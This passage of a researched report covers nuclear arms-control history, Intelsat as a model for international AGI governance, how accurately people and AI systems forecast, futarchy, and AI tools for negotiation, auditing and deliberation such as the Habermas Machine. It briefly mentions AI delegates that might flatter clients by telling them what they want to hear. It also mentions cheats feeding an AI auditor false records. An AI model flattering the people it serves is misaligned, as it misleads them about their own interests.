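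The Soviet position later softened a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in October 1946 a scientific adviser warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system. At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

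### Distrust and conflicting interests

Better inspection would have helped only if distrust was what kept the two countries from agreeing. The table uses invented numbers to show how much one country might value each possible outcome under three different assumptions.

| Outcome | It only lacks trust | It would gain by cheating | It wants a bomb in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country has the bomb | 3 | 2 | 1 |
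| Only this country has it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both have it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only its rival has it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the rival gives up the bomb. For a country held back only by distrust, the expected payoff is 3p if it gives up the bomb too, and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it keeps it. Giving up the bomb is better when p is above one half, so inspectors can solve the problem by convincing the country that its rival is more likely than not to give up the bomb.

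If p is the probability that its rival gives up the bomb, a country that would gain by cheating can expect 2p if it gives up the bomb and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, if it keeps it. Keeping the bomb is always better by 1, however much the country trusts its rival. A penalty can change this if it outweighs that gain. For example, if inspectors caught 30 per cent of cheats and each one caught lost 4, the average penalty for cheating would be 1.2. Two such countries would be willing to sign a treaty with this penalty, because each prefers a world without the bomb (2) to one in which both have it (1).

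A country that wants a bomb whether or not the other country has one would rather see both armed (2) than neither (1). If it signed the treaty, a big enough penalty could still stop it from cheating, but it would refuse to sign.

Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin wanted a bomb regardless of what the Americans proposed. He began a crash programme in August 1945, before they had proposed anything. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko's memory may be unreliable, and the record of Sobolev's remark comes from the American side, but neither problem affects the date of the crash programme.

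Gromyko also thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. By mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had in the talks, and both sides continued them for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The scientists had predicted the arms race fairly accurately, but a better forecast could not have reconciled the two governments' aims.

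### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later settled for a more limited agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian plants. In return, they could get help with nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear-armed states promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

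Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine countries are known or believed to have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on an American promise to defend them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

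### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat began among allies, with a technology that all of them could profit from. After the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy wanted a quick success in reply. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains that the United States already led in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. The telephone company AT&T was planning one, but Kennedy's government expected it to concentrate on the profitable traffic with Europe. The government wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide system with other countries.

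The American negotiators kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the Intelsat talks to finish quickly and avoid a one-country, one-vote rule. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they got a share of the profits, free access to the technology and a chance to win contracts. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology.

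The Intelsat agreements gave each country votes in proportion to its expected use of the system. Negotiators estimated use from telephone traffic. They included long-distance calls within a country, such as those to Hawaii, and this raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept it above 50 per cent however many countries joined.

The United States' allies still had some power in Intelsat. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 72.6 per cent at the start. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 per cent. With their votes, the United States had only 68.6 per cent, so it still needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States and those three countries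 could then go ahead without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### How the United States gave up its majority

The American majority was temporary. The interim agreements required the United States to call negotiations on permanent rules, and the talks began in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

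| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 | At most 40 per cent |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Prohibited | Possible after a set procedure |
| One country, one vote | No | In the Assembly of Parties, one of three governing bodies |

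The United States had expected to lose influence. All parties thought its technological lead would shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms at first and bargain for better ones later. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. They got geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and work with cheaper ground stations that poor countries could afford.

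The United States also had practical reasons to keep its promise. A worldwide system needed ground stations in other countries and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. Imposing a system on its allies would also have spoiled the propaganda victory.

Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet Union's rival organization, Intersputnik, opened in 1971 and stayed small. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to poor countries. Rich countries lost interest in supporting this arrangement, especially after the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in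 2001.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar think a joint project to build AGI could copy Intelsat's early design. A few allied countries would sign interim agreements quickly and put off the hardest questions. Weighted voting would give the United States primary control, but important decisions would need support from some of its allies. In their view, Intelsat shows that a leading country can gain more from a joint project than from acting alone. They do not claim that governments should build AGI together.

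In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which he presents as unfinished work, MacAskill favours an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, designed to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that letting companies build AGI and encouraging people worldwide to buy their shares would be more practical, especially if AGI arrives soon. Shareholders would receive some of the profits, but they would depend on the company's home government not to seize them.

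The comparison with satellites is weakest on military matters. Satellites had military uses, but armed forces built their own systems for secret messages. A country that left Intelsat would have lost a useful network without gaining a decisive weapon, whereas a member that left an AGI project and took the technology with it might gain military superiority. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a few close allies, such as the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and they think AI itself might help check that nobody misused the technology. A small membership would make the project easier to run, but it would exclude China, so talks between the United States and China would still have to deal with their rivalry.

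The leading country might also refuse to renegotiate. The 1964 bargain worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, whereas a lead in AI might grow if AI sped up its own development. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

They point out, however, that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. It needs advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The larger gains from AI could also make a deal easier, since even a small share might be enormous. But the allies would lose this bargaining power once the United States had enough chips or could make its own, so firm guarantees at the start would serve them better than a promise of later talks.

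### Institutions that expire

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill proposes that major new institutions of this kind should have reauthorization clauses, which end a law or institution after a fixed period unless its members vote to renew it. His example is Intelsat, which other countries were more willing to join when they knew the first rules were temporary.

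Intelsat's interim agreements required new negotiations, but members went on using the old rules until the new ones took effect nine years after the original signing. If the talks had dragged on, the United States would have kept its majority in the meantime, whereas a reauthorization clause would have closed the institution.

Letting the institution expire may not help the weaker members either. Suppose a joint AI project expires after ten years, and all its computers are in one country. If the members can't agree on renewal, that country keeps the computers and no longer has to share decisions about them. The expiry clause protects the other members only if the treaty also specifies who gets the equipment and the models, and somebody can enforce those terms.

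Members can also remove the time limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to withhold renewal until the nuclear powers disarmed.

### How often international organizations end

Most international organizations have no expiry date, but many end anyway. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, studied 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them had lasted less than a decade. As with national constitutions, this average understates how long a new organization is likely to last, because it leaves out the survivors.

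Governments replaced 61 of the 218 with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other bodies. Another 48 ended through inactivity. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, including the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002. Few treaties had an expiry clause, so the small number doesn't show that such clauses fail.

Organizations with worldwide membership lasted longer than regional ones, and those with many members lasted longer than those with few. A large membership may make an organization more adaptable, but countries are also more likely to join one that already works well.

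Survival also depended on the kind of work an organization did. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, security organizations were about 1.8 times as likely as economic ones to end without a successor or a merger, while technical and scientific organizations were about half as likely as economic ones. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, the First World War and its aftermath ended both security organizations but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The Universal Postal Union and what is now the International Telecommunication Union survived both world wars and still exist.

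An international AI project would do technical work, but its military importance would also make it resemble a security organization. Its members would be most likely to abandon it during a serious conflict, when they would also have the strongest reasons to use the technology against one another.

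## How well people and AI systems forecast

In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated how soon another country could build an atomic bomb, and they were off by only about a year. A single accurate forecast may be luck, so researchers judge forecasters on many questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began this work in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock had noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Over two decades he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. On average the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules that extended existing trends.

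### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Someone can achieve this without knowing much, by giving every event a probability equal to the rate at which such events usually happen. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

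Suppose that three people forecast whether each of 100 bills will pass, and 50 of them do.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for every bill | 0.25 | 50 |
| Skilled | 80% for 50 bills, of which 40 pass, and 20% for the rest, of which 10 pass | 0.16 | 60 |
| Overconfident | 95% and 5% for the same two groups of bills | 0.18 | 57 |

The cautious and skilled forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the skilled one's forecasts help anybody plan. The overconfident forecaster can sort the bills as well as the skilled one but is penalised heavily for mistakes, because each wrong answer adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the total. The Brier Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI explains, converts the Brier score using the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that a perfect forecaster gets 100 and an uninformed one gets 50.

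### Skilled forecasters over months and decades

From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world politics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the top 2 per cent "superforecasters" and had them work in teams. About 70 per cent kept the title the following year, more than luck alone would explain. Superforecasters tended to start with how often similar events had happened and adjust in small steps as news came in. About an hour of training in such habits made ordinary volunteers roughly 10 per cent more accurate.

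Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. A 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Evidence about longer periods is scarce. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster. Some knowledge of the distant future is therefore possible, but these questions were fairly easy. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons or change borders in any decade, so anyone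 who predicted no change was usually right.

### AI systems against the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which tests people and AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions about events, taken from websites where people trade or publish predictions.

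Several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI had already matched them on dataset questions in May, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on market questions, though the difference was well within the range of chance. The human scores came from 2024, so FRI had to adjust statistically for people and AI systems having answered different questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

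Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the market's estimate for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, Dominus (2026) works out how much this helps.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price unchanged | 70.9 |
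| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than guessing. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the superforecasters and Cassi came close. They may well have added something to the price, but the evidence is limited because the 39 superforecasters answered only once, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled two years later. A government asking about a new institution would have no market price to start from.

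Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots more directly. In its summer 2026 tournament, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. The bots had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the ten professionals in the summer 2026 tournament still beat every individual bot.

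In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions, such as whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, closed within the season. AI systems are good at such questions partly because they can read so much. For another recent Cup, an agent from the company Preseen worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The essay compares recent Cup successes to exhibition matches because the format is less strict than a head-to-head test.

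#### Leaked answers

Developers often test forecasting systems on past events so that they don't have to wait for results. The system may then find the answer in its training data or in a web page updated after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts and corrects for common biases. It reports that the system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, points out that the comparison used two rounds of questions that had already been settled. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, where lower is better. Leaks affected 1.65 per cent of the system's search results, and one question can involve many searches. If leaks had revealed the answers to 3 per cent of the questions, they could account for the whole difference in scores.

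ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid this problem by asking about the future, so their results are stronger evidence. But they mainly test short-range forecasts. ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest periods. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, but any young test would have the same limitation.

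### Forecasts of AI itself

Anyone planning for transformative AI also needs to know roughly when it will come, and forecasters give very different dates. FRI regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The two groups' best-known dates are more than twenty years apart, but the groups were answering different questions.

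| | FRI's panel, spring 2026 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | An AI company has a system that can do its best programmers' work, faster and more cheaply |
| Who decides whether it has happened | A majority of the panel | No panel; the scenario describes the event itself |
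| Condition | It happens before 2100 | None |
| Type of date | Median | Most likely |
| Date | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's date looks earlier than it otherwise would because it is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that the panel will agree. If it does, the expert gives a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and passes 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. Because of the question's wording, forecasters must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, which *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises.

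A most likely date, by contrast, can be much earlier than a median. Someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 12 per cent and 2030 10 per cent, and spread the rest over later years. Their median would be 2030, three years after their most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario appeared. Even after allowing for these differences, the two groups disagree about how quickly AI will improve, and recent results can partly test their views.

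*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including those Todd made as a member of FRI's panel, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% solved (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
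| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work | 3.4 (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated it.

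*AI 2027* has done better so far. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Its boldest predictions concern 2027 and later, so this record does not yet confirm them.

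Todd thinks he and many others went wrong by expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down. Superforecasters usually succeed by assuming that the future will resemble the past, but this habit may make them less accurate when a technology keeps accelerating. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports a more forgiving explanation from some experts, which is that AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a long list of misses may reflect one mistake. Knowing the subject does not seem to help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament about risks to humanity.

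Most forecasters, however, correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on national output and employment by now. A ministry could have predicted every AI test score correctly and still been wrong about when its income-tax revenue would fall.

### What these tests leave out

Someone designing a new constitution has to predict the effects of rules that no country has tried. Superforecasters start by asking how often similar things have happened, but there has never been a parliament of AI delegates or an army of machines loyal to democracy. Earlier reforms are only loosely comparable, and forecasters have to judge which ones are relevant.

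The effects may also take decades to appear. A forecaster predicting a month ahead can learn from hundreds of results in a few years, but one predicting 25 years ahead may see only one or two rounds of results in a career. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. AI could make testing easier. Researchers could remove everything an AI system knows about recent events and ask it to predict them, but they would have to be sure no hints remained.

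People also react to forecasts. Suppose a government plans a tax on capital, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the owners will move their wealth abroad if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.6 points to that chance, because owners don't want to be the last to leave. A forecast of 20 per cent would then raise the true chance to 32 per cent. The only accurate forecast is 50 per cent, since 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50, but publishing it would raise the chance of capital flight from 20 to 50 per cent.

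Paying forecasters for accuracy would make this worse. A forecast of 100 per cent would raise the true chance to 80 per cent and give an expected Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better). The accurate forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the forecaster would score better by starting a panic. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because publishing a forecast doesn't change the weather.

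### Conditional markets and futarchy

Designers mostly want to know what will happen with and without a given rule. In 2000 Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use betting markets to predict this. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on which policies would raise it.

Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 100. In one market, people trade an asset that will pay a dollar for each point of welfare, and all trades are cancelled if the policy does not pass. In a second market, they trade the same asset, but the trades are cancelled if the policy passes. If the asset costs $62 in the first market and $58 in the second, traders expect welfare to be four points higher with the policy, and the government must adopt it. Traders who know more can profit by correcting the price. Futarchy still depends on the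 measure, so a policy could win approval by exploiting a flaw in it, such as the jump in Bhutan's happiness index at 66 per cent.

#### Why a conditional price can mislead

The difference between the two prices may not equal the policy's effect. Suppose a stimulus law would always raise the chance of economic growth by 10 percentage points, from 80 to 90 per cent in a healthy economy and from 30 to 40 per cent in a weak one. The economy is equally likely to be healthy or weak, and traders don't yet know which. Parliament has an 80 per cent chance of passing the law if the economy is weak, but only a 20 per cent chance if it is healthy.

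- If the law passes, the chance of growth is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 per cent.
- If it doesn't, the chance is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent.

Traders who forecast perfectly would therefore make a helpful law look harmful, because its passage is a sign that the economy is weak. Futarchy reduces the problem by basing the decision on the market price, so that parliament's private knowledge no longer affects the decision. But news can still arrive between a trade and the decision, and traders have to consider what that news would have been if the policy passed.

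The government could remove the distortion by using a lottery to decide a few policies and paying out only on bets about those policies. The stimulus law would then be equally likely to pass in either kind of economy, and the prices would imply growth chances of 65 per cent with it and 55 per cent without it, which is the correct difference. Governments already use lotteries to test some welfare programmes, but few people would accept one for deciding who commands the army.

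AI forecasters could answer conditional questions without anyone having to place a bet. But when FRI tested AI systems about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement. An AI system could also estimate a cause by considering many background conditions together. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team, but no study has yet shown how well AI systems can do this. FRI is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

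#### Trials of futarchy

No country has tried futarchy. In 2003 DARPA, the American military research agency, planned a market on political events in the Middle East. Hanson helped design it, and it would have included conditional bets. Two senators attacked it as gambling on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

The real trials have come from cryptocurrency projects. Since late 2023, MetaDAO has used conditional markets to decide on proposals, which pass if traders expect them to raise the price of its token by more than a set margin. In 2025 another project, Optimism, used play money to choose which applicants should receive grants. Participants' estimates of what the grants would achieve were several times too high. These trials show that organisations can run such markets and act on the results. But a token has a constantly updated price, its holders mostly want that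 price to rise, and anyone unhappy with a decision can sell. Citizens have no comparable measure of welfare and can't leave so easily.

### Whether governments act on forecasts

American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. A 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found it more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports on the same questions. In 2020 the British government opened a forecasting website for officials, called Cosmic Bazaar, and about 1,300 people used it in the first year. The AI forecasting company Mantic has also worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. However, there is little public evidence of a minister changing a decision because of a forecast.

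*Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. One reason may be that a probability alone doesn't tell a minister what to do. Politicians also have weak incentives to act early. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated in 2009 that each dollar spent on disaster preparation saved about $15 in later damage, but they found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, not preparation.

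Forecasts are easier to act on when people have agreed beforehand how to respond. In July 2020, when forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh crossed a set threshold, the United Nations released $5.2 million before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that families who received cash from the scheme were about a third less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. The scheme could rely on decades of records of the same rivers, and everyone involved already agreed that hunger was bad.

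## How far AI helps people, firms and states to agree

Many agreements that would benefit every side never happen, unlike the flood scheme in Bangladesh. The parties may not find the right deal, may hide what they would accept, or may doubt that the others will keep their word. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of a 2026 series, describes AI tools for all three obstacles. Researchers have mostly tested tools for finding a deal, and the tools for checking that people keep one are still mainly designs.

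### Finding a deal

Suppose two countries disagree about fishing rights and tariffs. The first values getting its way on fishing at 8 points and on tariffs at 2, and the second has the opposite priorities. Each country gets 5 points if they split both issues evenly, but 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Negotiators could easily spot this trade, but twenty yes-or-no issues make more than a million possible packages (2²⁰), and people can compare only a few of them.

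In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that reads the relevant documents and asks its client about their priorities. The delegate then communicates with a neutral mediating system, run by a trusted third party, which searches for packages that every client would like. The delegate gives its client a proposal and an analysis of how hard it would be to get more. For group decisions, a similar system would interview up to 300 people separately, map where they disagree, propose a next step and revise it in response to complaints.

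Forethought thinks group facilitation is fairly feasible with current technology. Delegates are harder to build, because developers don't yet know how to ensure that a delegate pursues its client's deeper interests instead of telling the client what they want to hear.

### Revealing private information

People often have a reason to lie about what they would accept. Suppose a seller would take anything above $60 for a machine, and a buyer would pay up to $100. If both tell a mediator the truth and it sets the price halfway between their limits, the price is $80 and each gains $20. If only the seller lies, and claims to need at least $90, the price rises to $95. If the buyer also lies, and claims a limit of $70, the mediator finds no overlap and both lose a good deal.

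In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that better mediation can't fully solve this problem. If neither side knows the other's limit and a worthwhile trade is possible but not certain, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. Forethought accepts this and aims for systems in which the parties seldom gain by lying.

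A confidential intermediary could help with a narrower problem, the fear that a rival will exploit an honest offer. Suppose one AI company would pause development for six months if its rival did too, and the rival would pause for three. Neither wants to admit this first. An AI intermediary could question both in private and announce only that they would both accept three months. If the rival refused any pause, the intermediary would announce only that there was no deal. The rival would not learn about the six-month offer, but the willing company would learn that its rival had refused. Both companies would also have to trust the intermediary not to leak, and Forethought says the security needed for such high stakes isn't possible today.

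### Trusting that others will keep the deal

Forethought's design for confidential monitoring lets one organisation prove something to another without handing over its secrets. The two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all the first organisation's records and asks for anything that seems missing. It then reports its answers to both organisations, with an estimate of how likely it is that someone withheld or altered evidence. Afterwards, the auditor's operator deletes the records.

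This is one of the hardest tools to build, because a cheat could give the auditor convincing false records. Forethought suggests starting with ordinary legal and financial audits. It also proposes AI arbitrators that would settle disputes cheaply and could release money held in escrow, and parties could appeal to a human. Courts could enforce these rulings against a company but not against a nuclear power. Good monitoring also can't make parties want to cooperate. Stalin, for example, probably wanted a bomb whatever the Baruch Plan's inspectors might have reported.

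One proposed tool is software for people who write constitutions. It would model the incentives that a set of rules creates, predict how people might exploit the rules and suggest safer wording. A simple simulation could have shown the framers of the United States Constitution the risk of an electoral tie like the one in 1800, but only if someone had thought to assume that electors would vote along party lines. Forethought wants such software to be widely available, because a would-be dictator could use it to find the same weaknesses.

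### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of AI mediation, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

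1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model wrote many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, and the system used these predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election.
4. Members ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the members voted again.

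Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a generous bonus when the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine could outperform an experienced diplomat.

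Mediation raised agreement within groups by about 8 points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. But participants reported no change of view in 60.3 per cent of rounds and a shift towards the group in 30.1 per cent.

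Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. In rounds where a human mediator's statement won, groups converged about as much as they did with an AI mediator. The benefit may therefore come from having any good mediator who consults people privately, and AI may make such mediation faster and cheaper.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

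The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly was an experiment with no power to decide anything, so agreeing had few consequences for the participants. They also heard no expert evidence, and the machine could not check their facts.

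Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that AI help people discover where they already agree, and never write conclusions for them. People often misjudge what their opponents think, so an accurate picture of everyone's opinions can reveal agreement without persuading anyone.

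*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested AI in another limited role, helping people reflect on their own views before a group discussion. With the AI, the distance between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.45 after a static version of the exercise and 0.37 in a third condition. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three conditions, which suggests that the AI did not steer people. But the differences are modest, and groups drew closer together on average in every condition.

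### Public consultations with AI

In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county asked residents how the area should prepare for rapid growth. The consultation used Polis, a website where people submit short proposals and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies proposals with support across the groups. WNKY's *What Could BG Be?* reports 3,940 distinct ideas and 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. Nearly 8,000 people took part, casting about 130 votes each on average.

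Volunteers used the results to write the recommendations in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). According to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), these recommendations are the basis for a new comprehensive plan. The consultation therefore influenced official planning, which the Habermas Machine experiments did not attempt. But fewer than one in ten residents took part, and volunteers and local leaders decided how to turn the participants' ideas into recommendations.

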